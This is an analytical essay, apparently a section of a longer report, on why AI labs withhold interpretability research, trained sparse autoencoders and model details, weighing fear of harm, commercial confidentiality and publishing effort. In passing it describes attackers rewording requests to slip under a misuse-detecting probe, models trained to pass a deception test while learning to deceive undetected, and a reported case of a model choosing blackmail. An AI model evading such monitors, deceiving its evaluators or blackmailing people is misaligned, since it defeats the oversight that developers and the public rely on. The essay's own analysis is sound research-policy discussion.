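The training data could be the most sensitive of the four. Like a feature viewer, it could let rivals study OpenAI's sources, expose copyrighted or private writing, and help attackers poison training data by giving them texts sorted by feature. But the SAE does not contain its training texts, so OpenAI could have released the weights without them, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope.

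Releasing the SAE's weights would therefore have done little to help misuse but would certainly have revealed the width. Commercial confidentiality is the simplest explanation for withholding them. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid the work of documenting and hosting a very large file that few people could use without GPT-4's activations, particularly as it was dissolving the team responsible. Outsiders cannot tell whether a manager rejected the release or the researchers never asked for it.

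### The argument from harm

The best case for the hazard explanation concerns knowledge about how models work, which other developers could use to build more powerful ones. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, written in 2023, describes three ways this could happen:

- Changing a network to make it more interpretable could also make it more capable.
- An interpretability finding could inspire a new design.
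- Interpretability tools could speed up development by showing whether a model had learned what its developers wanted.

The post gives no example of a network that became more capable because researchers made it more interpretable. But it cites two papers on improving models, and their authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, the head raises the probability of "Potter".

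Apart from these two papers, the post found that studies of particular networks had led to very few capability gains. But interpretability may have done little harm only because it was not yet good enough to be useful, in which case the risk will grow as the methods improve. The post also argues that a few findings account for most of the benefit and harm, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. For example, a breakthrough in understanding superposition might also show how to build a transformer that needs a tenth of the computation.

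Another argument for secrecy applies to safeguards that attackers could learn to avoid. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues judged interpretability "relatively unproblematic to publish" compared with some research on resisting attacks, which could teach attackers how to defeat a model's defences. That distinction is less clear now, because Google has since developed probes that use Gemini's activations to detect misuse, and these are both an interpretability method and a defence. Attackers who could see a probe's score could rewrite a request until the score fell below the threshold for action. Without the score they have to guess, and each failed attempt gives Google a chance to notice them.

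Publishing a test for deception could cause a similar problem among developers. Another company could train its model until it passed the test, which might make the model honest or might only teach it to deceive in ways the test misses. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* calls this leaking the alignment test set and suggests keeping some tests in reserve.

Two of the researchers quoted in the post were less worried about publication. Stephen Casper noted that techniques for making a network more interpretable usually make it worse at its task, so other developers have little reason to copy them for profit. Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought research likely to do direct harm if published was mostly not worth doing. Researchers who follow his advice would have few dangerous results to withhold, and outsiders would have difficulty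 seeing their caution because it would affect which projects they started.

### The argument from competition

Commercial confidentiality is most convincing as an explanation for omissions inside published papers. In their work on Claude and Gemini, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's researchers described findings that sound dangerous: features for biological weapons, a jailbreak for bomb instructions and a model's willingness to choose blackmail. But each paper left out numbers that a rival might want, such as the model's size, layer numbers or absolute capability scores.

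Competition explains the omissions better than fear of speeding up AI development does, though that fear could lead to some of them. A lab with this fear should be at least as careful about its methods, which work on any model, as about the width of one model, but the labs publish many of their methods. A general method for studying models reveals little about a lab's product, so competition gives the lab less reason to withhold it than to withhold the product's dimensions.

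Publication can also be good for business. Delaney and colleagues expected impressive interpretability research to help a company hire technical staff, though few customers would notice it. This gives a company a reason to publish striking results on its own model while withholding details that would help a rival. They thought a company might also fear that better tools could bring forward laws requiring companies to explain their models' decisions. But if such laws were coming anyway, a company with a lead in interpretability would find it easier to comply.

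The evidence that competition keeps entire papers from appearing is weaker. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They link the decline to the *Financial Times* report that the lab was restricting papers for competitive reasons, and to its change from a pure research lab to the developer of Gemini. That change could reduce the number of papers even if the lab approved every one, because people building a product have less time to write. The figures also cover all generative AI research, not only interpretability.

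### Research that nobody writes up

The effort of publishing may keep more research unpublished than competition or fear of harm does. *On closed-door AI safety research* leans towards this view, although it began as an investigation of commercial motives, and some accounts from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also suggest this.

If effort is the main obstacle to publishing, outlets that require less work should lead labs to publish research they would otherwise keep private. The labs' experience supports this, since the Circuits Updates, Google DeepMind's forum posts and OpenAI's alignment blog all carry work that might not have justified a full paper. Some of this work might have appeared elsewhere anyway, so the outlets do not show exactly how much research had gone unpublished because of the effort involved.

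Releasing a trained tool takes more work than writing about it. Google DeepMind adjusted the finished *Gemma Scope* SAEs so that users could apply them directly to Gemma's activations, without the rescaling used in training. OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE takes rescaled activations as input. A release also needs instructions, storage and someone to answer questions, and the staff who trained the SAE may already have moved to another project.

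But saving effort can't explain omissions that took extra work. Anthropic's researchers used a simplified tokenizer in the Sonnet paper and changed the layout of the Haiku graphs so that height no longer showed the layer.

How much effort researchers put into writing papers also depends partly on company policy. A researcher has no time to write if the company assigns every free hour to the next model, and little reason to write if promotions depend on products. In either case, a commercial decision has stopped the paper without anyone reviewing or rejecting it.

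Unpublished findings can still spread between companies. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help labs with offices near one another. Researchers at universities and in other countries are less likely to hear about them, so they may lose more than the labs' rivals do when a finding goes unpublished.

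### How far the evidence separates the reasons

Commercial confidentiality best explains most of the model details and trained tools that the labs withhold. The effort of writing up results is probably the best explanation for most findings that never become papers, although the evidence for this comes mainly from the labs' own staff. Fear of harm is most convincing as a reason for withholding information about safeguards in use and the texts behind hazardous features. Reputation and legal exposure surely matter in some cases, but labs have little reason to admit this and outsiders have no good way to count those cases.

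The evidence is best for Anthropic, which has given reasons for withholding information more often than the other two labs. It cited both safety and competition when it withheld details of Claude 3 Sonnet, and competition alone would have been reason enough. METR accepted most of the redactions in the sabotage reports as commercial and at least one as necessary for public safety. Olah's account of an infohazard review suggests that fear of harm has some influence on interpretability papers. No outsider knows whether the review has ever stopped one, so that influence could be anything from negligible to large. The removal of books from the texts in the Haiku viewer is the clearest sign of a legal motive at any of the labs.

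OpenAI has said less, and its reasons are harder to separate. Its 2023 statement about GPT-4 probably accounts for the missing width, but the commercial explanation for withholding the SAE itself rests on the lack of a convincing alternative. Staff accounts conflict on whether OpenAI blocks research that draws attention to severe risks, and those that describe resistance do not mention interpretability. The effort of publishing explains at least some of the company's silence before it opened its alignment blog, but is a less convincing reason for withholding the trained SAEs from the persona experiments. OpenAI published code for earlier SAEs and linked to data from these experiments, so it knew how to prepare a release.

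The best comparison is within Google DeepMind, where the same team studies both Gemma and Gemini. The team released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 but none for Gemini. Press reports of the embargo, and of papers blocked for containing sensitive information about Gemini, support a commercial explanation. But the team had also lost confidence in SAEs by March 2025, so it may have no Gemini SAE that it considers worth releasing. For the probes that detect misuse, fear of harm is at least as plausible an explanation as competition, because full details would help the people the probes are meant to catch.
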